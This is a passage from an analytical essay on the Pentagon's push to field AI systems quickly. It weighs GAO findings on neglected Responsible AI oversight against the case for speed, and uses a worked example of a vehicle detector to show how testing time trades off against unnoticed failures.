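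But the strategy cannot explain most of what GAO found, because Hegseth issued it five months after the survey ended in August 2025. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before the present administration took office. Some of the neglect therefore began under leaders who described their priorities quite differently, so Hegseth's emphasis on speed cannot explain all of it.

Lack of means is the best-supported explanation. Besides the empty positions, the Marine Corps reported that the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. An official who understands distribution shift may still be unable to check for it if the vendor won't describe the training images.

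Even so, the shortage that the three remaining staff faced may have reflected their superiors' priorities. In February 2025, Hegseth ordered that no vacant civilian position be filled without his approval, and GAO later found that the department had no plan to review the effects of its workforce cuts, as Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports. It is not clear whether that freeze kept the seven positions empty. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during a restructuring that followed the office's transfer to the under secretary for research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, as saying that the same move let it work "much more quickly".

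None of these documented causes requires anyone to misunderstand machine learning. However, GAO audited whether the department followed its guidance, not what officials believed, so it would probably have missed such misunderstandings. If an official did not see why a fixed model needs monitoring, the survey would show only that the official had not arranged any.

### The case for fielding sooner

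Supporters of faster adoption argue that waiting also harms people. A unit without the vehicle detector relies on tired analysts who miss many vehicles, some of which may carry people who attack the unit. Test reports record the new system's errors but rarely include what happened to troops who went without it. Hegseth described this trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

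They also expect to learn more from use than from tests. The January strategy calls for getting AI to operators, "gathering feedback within days not years", and updating faster than an enemy can adapt. This suits learned systems fairly well, because nobody can photograph every kind of terrain in advance, and the department's test guidebook says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. If a system's weaknesses only show up in real conditions, it makes some sense to field it quickly, at least where mistakes do little harm.

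A slow test may also be useless to a commander, because the vendor may replace the model before the report is finished. The delay can also leave a unit with a less accurate model. On Guo and colleagues' questions about pictures and videos, the best model did far better than an earlier one from the same company. A unit that waited for a full evaluation of the earlier model might have ended up with a well-documented but much worse system.

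Competition with other countries adds to the urgency. Emil Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The slogan is hard to test, and fielding a detector first would help little if it failed over sand. But the argument about late fielding doesn't depend on the slogan, and an official who understood learned systems thoroughly could accept that argument. So a decision to move fast is not by itself evidence of misunderstanding.

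### The critics' reply

Critics answer that accepting more acquisition risk lowers operational risk only if somebody finds the faults soon after fielding. If nobody does, the troops face both risks. Warren and the other members of Congress make this argument about weapons in general, and it is stronger for machine learning systems because so many of their failures give no obvious sign.

Feedback from the field is also lopsided. Suppose the detector marks 100 objects in a month, of which 20 are rocks, and misses 40 real vehicles. Analysts reviewing the marks will correct the 20 rocks, but nobody will report the 40 vehicles, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Retraining the model on those corrections may make it more cautious. It would then mark fewer rocks and miss even more vehicles, so the unit would complain less even though the detector had become more dangerous to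 rely on.

Usage figures have a similar weakness. People might use a detector heavily because it is good or because their commander told them to, and they would keep using it if it missed vehicles and they didn't notice. The strategy's measure of mission impact could correct for this, but it is much harder to calculate than the number of log-ins. A project leader whose ranking depends on speed also has a reason not to look closely for problems.

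Learning through use also takes people. Someone has to collect the failures, work out their cause, test the update and warn other units. The cuts to DOT&E and the empty positions in the Responsible AI Division therefore weaken the case for speed, which depends on that learning. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, DOT&E had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Their removal makes it harder for one program to learn from another's mistakes.

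Better testing also does not have to be slower. GAO notes that the department considers modernizing its tests crucial to delivering weapons faster. A tester who joins a program early can point out the need for desert images while the engineers are still collecting data, which is much quicker than discovering the gap after the model is finished.

### Would anyone notice?

The two sides disagree more about what happens after learned systems fail than about how often they fail. Supporters of speed tend to assume that failures will be visible, that a unit can survive them, and that an update will fix them, while critics tend to assume that failures will go unnoticed and will affect every unit with the same model at once.

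Suppose 100 vehicles pass through a unit's area each month, and its analysts find 60 of them without help. A new detector would probably find 80, but it has a 10% chance of doing badly in local conditions and finding only 30. The table gives the average number of vehicles found over two years, assuming that a test always reveals a bad detector and that the unit then goes back to its analysts.

| Decision | Vehicles found in two years |
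|---|---|
| Field at once, and nobody notices if the detector is bad | 1,800 |
| Field at once, and the unit notices within a month | 1,869 |
| Test for three months first | 1,818 |
| Test for a year first | 1,656 |

A year of testing is the worst choice here, which supports the complaint about slow tests. Three months of testing is better than immediate fielding if a bad detector would go unnoticed, but worse if the unit would notice within a month. Testing is worthwhile for up to four months in the first case and for only about five days in the second. Two officials who agree on every number about the detector could therefore still disagree about whether to field it, because they disagree about how soon the unit would notice a bad one.

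The calculation counts only missed vehicles. For a munition that attacks what the detector marks, a false detection could kill someone, and even one month with a bad version might be unacceptable. For a chatbot on GenAI.mil that drafts routine memos, the person who asked for the draft will usually read it and catch many of the errors. The 30-day target in Hegseth's strategy does not distinguish between models for office work and models for battle management, although the case for speed is far stronger for office work.

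A small check could give each side much of what it wants. If an analyst locates 20 vehicles in the new area without the detector's help, a good detector should find about 16 of them and a bad one about six. If the unit rejected any detector that found 11 or fewer, it would make the wrong choice only about 1% of the time, whether the detector was good or bad. The check might take a few days, so the unit could do it before fielding the detector and repeat it every month, provided a commander was willing to spare the analyst.
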